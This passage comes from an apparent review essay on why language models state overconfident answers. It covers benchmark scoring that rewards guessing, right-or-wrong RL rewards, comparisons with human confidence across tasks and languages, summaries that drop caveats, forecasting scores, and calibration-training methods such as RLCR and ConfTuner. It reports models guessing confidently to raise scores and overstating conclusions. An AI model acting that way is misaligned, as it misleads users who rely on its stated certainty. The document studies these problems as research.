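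Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they did this with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The models still guessed too often when the prompt stated the penalty, so their guessing was not only a sensible response to unstated rules.

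The proposed effect of test scoring on models is indirect. Few developers train directly on these benchmarks' scores, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, which favours models that guess. The case study shows that this incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped any model. The proposal also has a practical weakness, as Kalai and colleagues note, because real users rarely say how serious an error would be.

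Scoring by accuracy explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't explain why they answer without hedging, unless graders count a hedged answer as no answer. If the grader checks only the year, "It was 1931" and "I'm not sure, but my best guess is 1931" earn the same point.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, accept the argument about guessing, but instead of changing the existing scores, they would have every leaderboard report calibration next to accuracy. They found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Reporting calibration separately may not be enough, because Humanity's Last Exam already does so and still uses accuracy as its main score. Its calibration error was above 70% for most models when Kalai and colleagues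 looked.

### Overconfidence from right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make token probabilities overconfident without any human example of overconfidence. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and on each of them its favoured answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time. Under log loss, the best probability for the favoured answer is 0.7. Now suppose the model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives its favoured answer with probability *q*, its expected reward is

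$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at *q* = 1, so training pushes the probability towards 100%, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time. Developers often limit how far the model can move from its starting point, so the probability may not get that high.

Because RLHF maximizes a score, it would tend to concentrate probability on the answers raters like best even if they had no bias against hedges. The loss of token-probability calibration after RLHF is therefore poor evidence that raters prefer certainty. Changes in wording, such as the shift from hedges to boosters in the GPT-3 family, are better evidence.

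Right-or-wrong rewards better explain confident guessing in recent reasoning models. Developers train these models heavily on problems with checkable answers, where a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer and no rater is involved. This explanation also fits the results for Tülu 3, whose confident errors increased again when its developers added this kind of training after preference training.

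But such training doesn't force a model to answer every question. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the SimpleQA questions without the safeguard. On the same test, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. The company's later reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, answered slightly fewer correctly but made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

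Raters' dislike of hedges seems to explain the flat tone of reasoning models better than rewards for correct final answers do, since those rewards don't depend on the surrounding wording. Instruction tuning on example answers by well-informed writers could produce the same tone. Most reasoning models have had all three kinds of training, so we can't tell from their finished answers how much each contributed.

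## Models and people compared on questions, across languages and in summaries

If models copy people's overconfidence, they should be overconfident on the same kinds of questions as people, and by about as much. They should also hedge more in languages whose speakers hedge more, and keep the hedges in texts they summarize. Researchers have tested all of these predictions, with mixed results. Resemblance by itself is weak evidence of copying, because almost any judge would show some of the same patterns of error as people.

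### Confidence and difficulty in eleven models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the psychologists' experiments. The team included Don Moore, who distinguished overestimation from overprecision with Paul Healy in 2008. They registered their plan in advance, then tested eleven models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. When each set counts equally, the averages are 80% and 73%, so the size of the gap depends somewhat on the mix of questions. The table gives averages over the eleven models.

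| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 82% | 94% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 84% | 59% |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% |
| Supplied answers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, as people tend to be. The average for the logic puzzles combines four models that got at least 95% right with seven that got between 29% and 45% right. Those seven had average confidence between 64% and 90%. The HaluEval prompt differed by telling the models that the supplied answers were their own. That may have raised the ratings, as ownership bias did in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 rated these answers at 96% on average and OpenAI's o3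 at 54%.

The six sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for a guess *k* and an allowed error *r*:

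$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of living to age *i*, given the age already reached, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that a person who reaches age *i* dies at that age. Because the score is a probability and not a count of right answers, luck doesn't affect how easy or hard a question looks.

The hard-easy effect was still there. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

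### Why a hard-easy effect needs no imitation

Merkle's argument that almost any judge will show this effect applies to models too. Suppose confidence follows a straight line, *c* = *a* + *bp*, where *p* is the true chance of being right. Then

$$\text{overconfidence} = c - p = a - (1-b)\,p$$

If *b* is below 1, overconfidence falls as questions get easier and eventually becomes underconfidence. A line through the two LifeEval results has *b* of about 0.56 and *a* of about 29 points, so overconfidence becomes underconfidence where the true chance is about 66%. A formula with these two numbers would reproduce both results without any learning from people. In the extreme case, a program that prints "70%" after every answer is 20 points overconfident on questions it gets right half the time and 25 points underconfident on questions it gets right 95% of the time.

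Michael and colleagues measured how much each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. Their coefficient is close to 1 if a model's confidence stays the same as questions get harder, and close to 0 if its confidence fully adjusts for difficulty. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. The average was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models had almost no overconfidence on LifeEval, with 53.5% confidence against a true probability of 54.2%.

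Some reasoning models may have used memorized figures from the life tables. A language model that checked the responses found strong signs of this in 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7's coefficient was also low, at 0.18. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers excluded every response with signs of memorized figures.

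All eleven models learned from human text, so a habit copied from that text doesn't easily explain why the effect is strong in some and nearly absent in others. Rounding looks more clearly like a human habit, but it varied too. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' ratings were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models and 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About a fifth of all whole percentages are multiples of 5, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had no visible preference for them on this task.

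### People and models on similar tasks

Michael and colleagues had no human participants. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the people in Moore and Healy's quizzes. The models answered physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. Like people, they were more overconfident on harder questions, but their confidence changed less with difficulty. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% on high-school biology to 29% on expert physics, while its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.56, which implies that its confidence barely changed.

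The comparison is loose because the models answered different questions from Moore and Healy's, which were not available. It is still evidence that the models don't closely copy people, because a model that did would be expected to lower its confidence more than these did.

Xu and colleagues also found that answering the questions made the models more confident. In one condition, a model answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. In another, it estimated how many it would get right but didn't answer them. Leaving out the answers reduced the average calibration error from 0.39 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 0.25 to 0.14 for Llama and from 0.18 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o got 36% right, but it estimated 78% after answering and 25% without answering. On some easy biology questions, leaving out the answers made calibration worse.

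Models seem to have learned stereotypes about how confident different people are. They stated higher confidence when Xu and colleagues told them to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, but their accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Claude also stated lower confidence when answering as a woman than as a man, and lower confidence as someone aged 18–24 or over 55 than as someone in between. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less with gender and age. These stereotypes probably come from human text, but a model can learn them without learning how often confident people are wrong.

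### Estimates before and after a task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to estimate their total scores as well as their confidence in single answers. In three of the five studies, participants estimated their scores before and after the task, without being told in between which answers were right. The three tasks were to identify 20 quick sketches, as in Pictionary, to answer 22 two-option trivia questions, and to answer 30 two-option questions about life at an unnamed university. Each cell in the table gives the average score, followed in brackets by the estimates before and after the task.

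| Participants | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 (13.1, then 12.9) | 11.5 (11.2, then 9.7) | 15.5 (18.0, then 16.7) |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 (13.2, then 16.1) | 13.8 (17.1, then 17.2) | 16.3 (22.7, then 22.9) |
| Gemini | 0.9 (10.0, then 14.4) | 9.8 (14.8, then 16.5) | 16.7 (17.8, then 20.2) |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 16.2 (14.1, then 15.1) | 19.3 (18.9, then 20.3) |
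| Claude Haiku | – | 13.2 (14.8, then 13.7) | 14.1 (18.0, then 17.5) |

People lowered their estimates every time. This didn't always make the estimates more accurate, and after the trivia people thought they had done worse than chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet raised their estimates every time. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20, yet its estimate rose from 10 to more than 14. Claude Haiku lowered its estimates in both of its tasks.

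Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of struggling with a question, while most of these chatbots seem unable to do so. This difference is evidence against the idea that chatbots reproduce people's judgements of their own performance. It is weaker evidence about what they copy from text, since people rarely write down how many questions they expect to get right and then revise the number.

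The chatbots were no worse than people overall. When they predicted football results and Oscar winners, they estimated their own scores about as accurately as people did, or more accurately. The researchers chose tasks with answers that a chatbot couldn't easily look up. In Bittel's article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Oppenheimer said that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web, answered correctly and been well calibrated.

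A stricter test of copying is whether people and models are overconfident on the same items. For the sketches, people's and ChatGPT's overconfidence had a correlation of 0.91 across words. For the university questions, the correlations between people and the four chatbots ranged from 0.51 to 0.67. For the trivia, they were close to zero (0.01 to 0.11), although most pairs of chatbots were overconfident on similar questions.

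Even the high correlations could arise without copying. A bad drawing of an owl lowers accuracy for both people and models, and if their confidence falls less than their accuracy, their overconfidence rises. People and ChatGPT tended to get the same sketches wrong, with a correlation of 0.87 in accuracy. On the trivia, where they tended to get different questions wrong, the resemblance in overconfidence disappeared.

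### The shape of the confidence scale

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to test whether models inherit overconfidence. They generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that the models were unlikely to have seen, and gave them to five models and people recruited online. People were right 66% of the time and stated 70% confidence, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The models were overconfident by between 20 points (OpenAI's o1) and 60 points (GPT-3.5), although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people.

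People and the better models were similarly accurate only when they were completely sure. Answers that people gave at 100% confidence were right 81% of the time, about the same as for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For every 10 points that confidence fell, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and 25 points for GPT-4o and o1. At that rate, a model that is right 81% of the time at 100% confidence would be right only 56% of the time at 90%. When people gave 50%, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident. They chose 50% more often than any other rating, for nearly 35% of answers.

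The models' confidence numbers thus fall in a narrow range near the top of the scale, where a small drop in confidence goes with a large drop in accuracy. The models could have picked up the high numbers from human text, but this group of people did not use the scale that way. The models and the people were also unsure about different questions, since the correlation between their average confidence on each question was only 0.082. The correlation may have been lowered by averaging over only a few people, which is unreliable, but such a low figure is hard to reconcile with models copying people's confidence question by question.

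Seeing the models' answers also made people more overconfident. In a second experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's confidence. If people then write with that extra confidence, future models may learn it from their text.

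### Hedging in different languages

Speakers of some languages hedge more than others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites linguistic research reporting that Japanese speakers often use weak expressions such as "I think" by default, English and French speakers prefer moderate ones, and German and Mandarin speakers use more strong ones. A model that copies its training text should show the same differences.

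Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models the same 7,494 exam questions in all five languages. Each prompt contained ten sample answers, five sounding certain and five uncertain, with phrases suggested by crowd workers. Raters sorted GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong. In Japanese, 59% were weak, compared with about 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong expressions made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The lower share in German than in Mandarin also fits a comparison cited by Thelwall, which found more hedging in German applied linguistics articles than in Chinese ones.

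This is some of the better evidence that models copy how often people hedge. The questions were the same in every language, and the sample answers always had equal numbers of certain and uncertain phrases, so neither explains the differences. But the phrases differed between languages, and a "certain" phrase in Japanese may be milder than one in Mandarin. All three models had also been through post-training, which could have taught them each language's conventions from example answers. Testing base models without sample phrases would help settle this.

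The models copied how often speakers hedge, but this did not make their wording accurate. The table compares the error rate for all answers with the error rate for answers that used strong expressions of certainty.

| Model | Wrong answers | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | With strong expressions | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
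| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With strong expressions | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Both models made more confident errors outside English, but they also made more errors in general. Llama's answers were about as likely to be wrong with strong expressions of certainty as without them. This could happen even if German writers aren't overconfident, because Llama could have learned how they express certainty while knowing too little to answer exam questions in German. Theory predicts that an imitator will fail to express this kind of gap in its knowledge.

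A Japanese hedge may also convey less doubt than an English one. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual speakers the openings of chatbot answers and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. For every kind of marker, including hedges, the Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English. Counting hedges would make GPT-4o look much more cautious in Japanese, but readers would not necessarily see it that way.

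In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI model sounded in 560 answers that GPT-5 mini had worded. The speakers gave a range for each answer, such as 40% to 65%. Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower values than most other groups did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident phrases higher values. The Japanese result seems to conflict with the heavy reliance that Rathi and colleagues found, but the two studies used different phrases, and Rathi and colleagues measured whether people decided to look an answer up rather than how confident it sounded.

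Terranova and colleagues then compared four ways of measuring confidence in 23 open models, both base and instruction-tuned, with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, then hedged wording and finally stated percentages. Calibration was better in English than in every other language except French, where the difference was not significant. Lower accuracy in the other languages did not fully explain the gap.

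They also found that instruction tuning made the internal readings less calibrated but improved both kinds of stated confidence. This agrees with most of Proskurina and colleagues' comparisons and conflicts with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results. One likely reason stated confidence improved is that base models often fail to follow a request for a confidence rating. Some stated ratings were below 25% on questions with four options, although a model's preferred answer should get at least 25%.

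The study does not compare how often models hedge in each language, so it can't confirm the pattern in Japanese and Mandarin. Neither study measured how well calibrated speakers of these languages are. If speakers of one language were more overconfident than speakers of another on the same questions, and models differed in the same way, that would be much stronger evidence of inheritance than a difference in hedging.

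### Caveats lost in summaries

When a model summarizes a text, its input includes the author's hedges, so it would keep them if it simply copied the text's certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that were broader in the summaries. For example, "the drug reduced pain in the patients we studied" might become "the drug reduces pain", which drops the limit on who benefited without adding a word like "certainly".

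Most of the models broadened conclusions even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. This is evidence against simple copying, because the models changed the cautious version they were given in the prompt, and newer models should be better at copying a text.

But models may be copying how people summarize. Thelwall found that abstracts often state the main result more strongly than discussion sections do, except in the two journals from the humanities and social sciences. A model trained on many papers and their abstracts could learn to cut caveats first. Comparing its summaries with human-written summaries of the same papers would show whether it cuts more caveats than people do.

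A model given only a paper's abstract could also keep every hedge in it and still sound more certain than the paper's discussion section. The overstatement would then come from people's choice of text.

At University of California Health, AI tools turn recorded conversations between doctors and patients into draft notes, which clinicians then edit. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the final versions. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedges where there had been none in 4,803 sections and removed all hedges in 3,135. Their edits made the wording less certain in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. Most often, they replaced "likely" with "possibly".

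The drafts may have sounded too sure to the clinicians, but the hedge counts are weaker evidence of this than they appear. The number of hedges in reworded passages rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, but the passages also became 43% longer, so the rate rose only from about 29 hedges per 1,000 words to 30. The count also leaves out the 216,199 sentences that clinicians deleted completely, and it treats common words such as "or" and "if" as hedges.

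The hedges missing from the drafts may never have been spoken. A doctor who tells a patient "it's a virus" may write "likely viral infection" in the record, partly for legal protection. A draft that kept the spoken wording would be faithful to the conversation but sound too certain for a medical note. So these edits don't show that the tools removed hedges from the conversation, whereas the models in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee did remove limits from the texts they summarized.

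### The newest chatbots

Most of these comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers seldom publish calibration results for their newest models. Dai and Wang's results suggest that at least some recent models still overstate their certainty in numbers.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 ordinary questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several also left out necessary caveats and described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

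These are unhedged errors about where or when a rule applies, much like the broadened conclusions in scientific summaries. Some of this may come from human text, since a page that was correct when written doesn't become more hedged as it goes out of date. Full Fact did not investigate the cause, and 22 questions are too few to estimate how well calibrated chatbots are in general.

### What forecasting scores show

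AI systems do much better when asked to give probabilities for future events. The forecasting website Metaculus runs FutureEval, a benchmark in which developers enter bots built on language models. In the round from January to May 2026, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions for comparison with the ten best bots. In the next round, from May to August, the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been similarly small in spring 2026, and 20 points a year before that.

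The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported a similar result on another benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. The AI systems would be unlikely to do so well if they gave every forecast a 95% probability.

A good score doesn't prove good calibration, because it also depends on how much a forecaster knows. Suppose that half of 100 events will happen. One forecaster knows only this and gives every event a 50% chance, which is perfectly calibrated and earns a Brier score of 0.25. Another can sort the events into two equal groups, one where 95% happen and one where 5% do, but gives every event in the first group a 100% chance and every event in the second 0%. This forecaster is overconfident but scores much better, at 0.05. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters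 Are Here* also points out that forecasting scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with other forecasters' scores, because questions vary in difficulty.

A system may also do well by relying on human forecasts. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current prediction-market price, which reflects what many people expect. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that repeated the price would do well on these questions without judging its own uncertainty.

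The best bots are also quite different from a chatbot that answers a question once. A 2025 Metaculus survey found that their developers often combine several forecasts and improve the prompts after checking the bot's reasoning on past questions. In a later round, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that these choices make a much larger difference when everyone uses leading models. *FutureEval* also ranks models given the same fixed prompt, which is closer to everyday use, but that prompt still asks for a forecast.

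Forecasting results show that systems built on current models can produce useful probabilities when the task demands them, but they don't show how often a flat statement in an ordinary answer is true. Someone who asks a chatbot when a bridge opened usually gets a sentence without a probability. The chatbot may also have a false but plausible date to offer, whereas nobody expects it to know next quarter's sales already.

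## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

Comparing finished models can show at which stage overconfidence appears, but a base model and its assistant differ in many ways at once. Some researchers have instead changed only the training text or only the reward, and measured the effect. Changing the text tests inheritance more directly. The reward experiments are harder to interpret, because a well-designed reward could remove overconfidence whatever its cause.

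### Labels on pretraining text

The cleanest experiment would be to pretrain two models on the same claims in different wording. The first would train on text in which writers hedge the claims that often turn out to be false, and the second on text in which they state every claim flatly. If only the second model overstated its certainty, the wording would be the cause. If both overstated it to nearly the same degree, the more likely cause would be that the models lack some of the writers' knowledge.

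A milder change is to label each document with its source, topic or quality. In principle this could affect the model's certainty, since the model could learn from the labels that "definitely" means less in a forum argument than in an encyclopedia.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested labels on artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly. Each grammar was set by five choices, each between two sets of rules, which gave 32 possible grammars. The researchers trained small models on strings from these grammars. In some runs, half of the strings began with labels that revealed one, three or all five of the choices.

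When the models were then tested without labels, calibration was the same. Next-token ECE fell during training whether or not the model had seen labels, and by the end confidence matched accuracy. The theory of log loss predicts this, because a label gives the model more information but doesn't change how training scores its probabilities.

Training with labels made the model worse at completing short strings. Given the first five tokens of a string, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and the model trained with all five labels never did. With 25 tokens, the two did about equally well (82% and 83%). The labelled model had apparently come to rely on labels to identify the grammar and needed more text when they were missing. A chatbot that had learned from labels how far to trust each kind of source might similarly struggle with a short, unlabelled question.

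The experiment gives little evidence about stated confidence, because strings in an artificial grammar are neither true nor false and contain no word like "certainly". Higuchi and colleagues also cite studies that added web addresses, human preference scores or markers of a source's reliability to real text. The effects they describe are on task performance, toxicity and which information the model relies on, not on how sure it sounds.

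### A chatbot trained on Reddit

*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to showing what a model learns from human conversation alone. It tested BlenderBot, a chatbot trained to predict replies in 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then in a smaller set of conversations. BlenderBot got 4.8% of TriviaQA questions right. It answered 29% of the questions confidently, and only 14% of those confident answers were right.

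So a model can be badly overconfident without a reward model in its training, as we would expect if it copied people's tone without having their knowledge. But raters influenced the test indirectly. The team chose this version of BlenderBot because people had found it the most engaging, and its settings required at least 20 tokens per answer, which ruled out a plain "I don't know".

BlenderBot's tone was also fairly informative. By these figures, only about 1% of its other answers were right, and most of those expressed doubt or admitted ignorance.

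Mielke and colleagues then trained a second model, a calibrator, to estimate from BlenderBot's internal representations whether an answer was right. They also fine-tuned BlenderBot to reword its answers at a chosen level of confidence, so that a doubtful answer could become "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." Together, these changes made BlenderBot's wording match its accuracy much more closely. The model already contained the information it needed to hedge better, but it had not learned to use that information well from training on conversations.

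### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had GPT-3 write its own confidence, without a separate calibrator. They used arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so copying people's confidence would not produce good calibration.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (Lin et al., 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence rating. The rating was GPT-3's accuracy on problems of the same type. If GPT-3 got 44% of the problems of one type right, every answer to a problem of that type was rated 44%, whether or not it was correct.

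The skill carried over moderately well to new problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", GPT-3's Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for always stating the same confidence. But GPT-3 was underconfident on these questions, since it got far more of them right than of the problems it had trained on (a median of 65% against 21%). On multiplication and division, it did no better than always stating the same confidence (0.155 against 0.153).

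Showing GPT-3 50 rated examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. That few examples could hardly teach it which problems it gets wrong, so Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given it features related to its own accuracy.

They also tried different labels for the confidence levels. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest". So the model didn't need the meanings that confidence words have in human text, at least after it had learned what the labels meant from thousands of examples.

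### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning data can also determine what a model does when it doesn't know an answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from the observation that some training questions concern things the base model never learned. It can't work out the right answers to these, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like. The best it can do is one "blind guess" for all of them:

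$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *P* is a distribution over responses, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the target response or the reward for example *i*, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would give this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this by training three copies of the base model Llama 2 7B on the same TriviaQA questions. One copy was trained to give the correct answer to every question. Another was trained to say "I don't know" to the questions the base model usually got wrong. The third was trained to say "I don't know" just as often, but to random questions. As test questions became less familiar, the copy trained on correct answers gave more and more wrong ones, while the copy with targeted abstentions said "I don't know" more and more. The copy with random abstentions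 said this about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Training on correct answers taught the model to guess, and adding expressions of ignorance helped only when they matched what this particular model didn't know. This may also help explain why confident errors quadrupled when Tülu 3's developers tuned it on example answers, some of which the base model probably didn't know.

Rewards had a similar effect. In one experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options would score 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when doing so scored 0.

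All these models had the same pretraining, so human text can't explain the differences between them. But the experiments concern only whether a model answers, not how sure it sounds when it does.

### A reward for accurate percentages

Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards ignore stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1 after its answer and receives

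$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *p*. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is therefore highest at 70% confidence, where it is 0.49. It falls to 0.40 at 100% confidence and to 0.45 at 50%.

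RLCR also gives the model an incentive to answer correctly. When the model's stated confidence equals its probability of being correct, *p*, the expected reward is *p*², so answers that are more likely to be correct earn more. Under the Brier score alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct would earn at most −0.21 on average, while deliberate nonsense with 0% confidence would earn 0. A logarithmic score has a similar problem even when added to the point for correctness, since an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn at most −0.19 on average, and nonsense with 0% confidence would again earn 0.

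Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked information it needed. They also trained a second copy that was rewarded only for right answers. The table also gives averages over six sets of questions not used in training, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

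| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the calibration error was about half the base model's but still seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The model's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about as well on those datasets as on HotpotQA (the AUROC was almost the same), so it had learned a way of ranking its answers that worked in new subjects, but it hadn't learned how high its ratings should be there.

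In the first row, the base model got only 40% of its HotpotQA answers right. If it was overconfident at every level, its stated confidence averaged about 93%. This bears on inheritance because no rater or reward had shaped those numbers. But Proskurina and colleagues got an average confidence of only 46% from the same base model with a different prompt, so the prompt may explain the 93% as much as anything the model learned about human confidence.

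For the copy trained with the correctness reward, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and on the other sets, and the AUROC is 0.50, so this copy must have claimed complete certainty in practically every answer. Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, which is true of the other sets. On HotpotQA the ECE fell, because accuracy rose by 23 points and confidence by only about 7. The reward made overconfident statements more extreme, but most of the excess confidence was there before this training.

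The RLCR prompt also told the model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number. To see whether this explained the gains, the researchers gave the same prompt to the copy trained on correctness alone. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR copy to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

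The model's confidence was still somewhat inconsistent. When it gave several different answers to one question, at most one could be right, so its confidence in them should have totaled no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other subjects.

### From percentages to words

A model could learn to state its confidence accurately as a percentage and still sound too sure in ordinary prose. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on percentages also improves how a model expresses certainty in words.

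Their method, also called ConfTuner, doesn't wait for the model to write one number. It reads the probability *q<sub>i</sub>* that the model gives to each whole percentage *i* from 0 to 100, and averages the Brier score over all of them:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\,\Big(z - \frac{i}{100}\Big)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected loss is a fixed amount plus the average squared distance between *i*/100 and *p*. It is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to *p*.

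Li and colleagues trained three assistants with 2,000 HotpotQA questions each, which took about four minutes. They then tested the assistants on HotpotQA and four other sets covering trivia, school mathematics, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions. The arrows show the change from before to after training.

| Assistant | HotpotQA: ECE | Four other sets: ECE | Four other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
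| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

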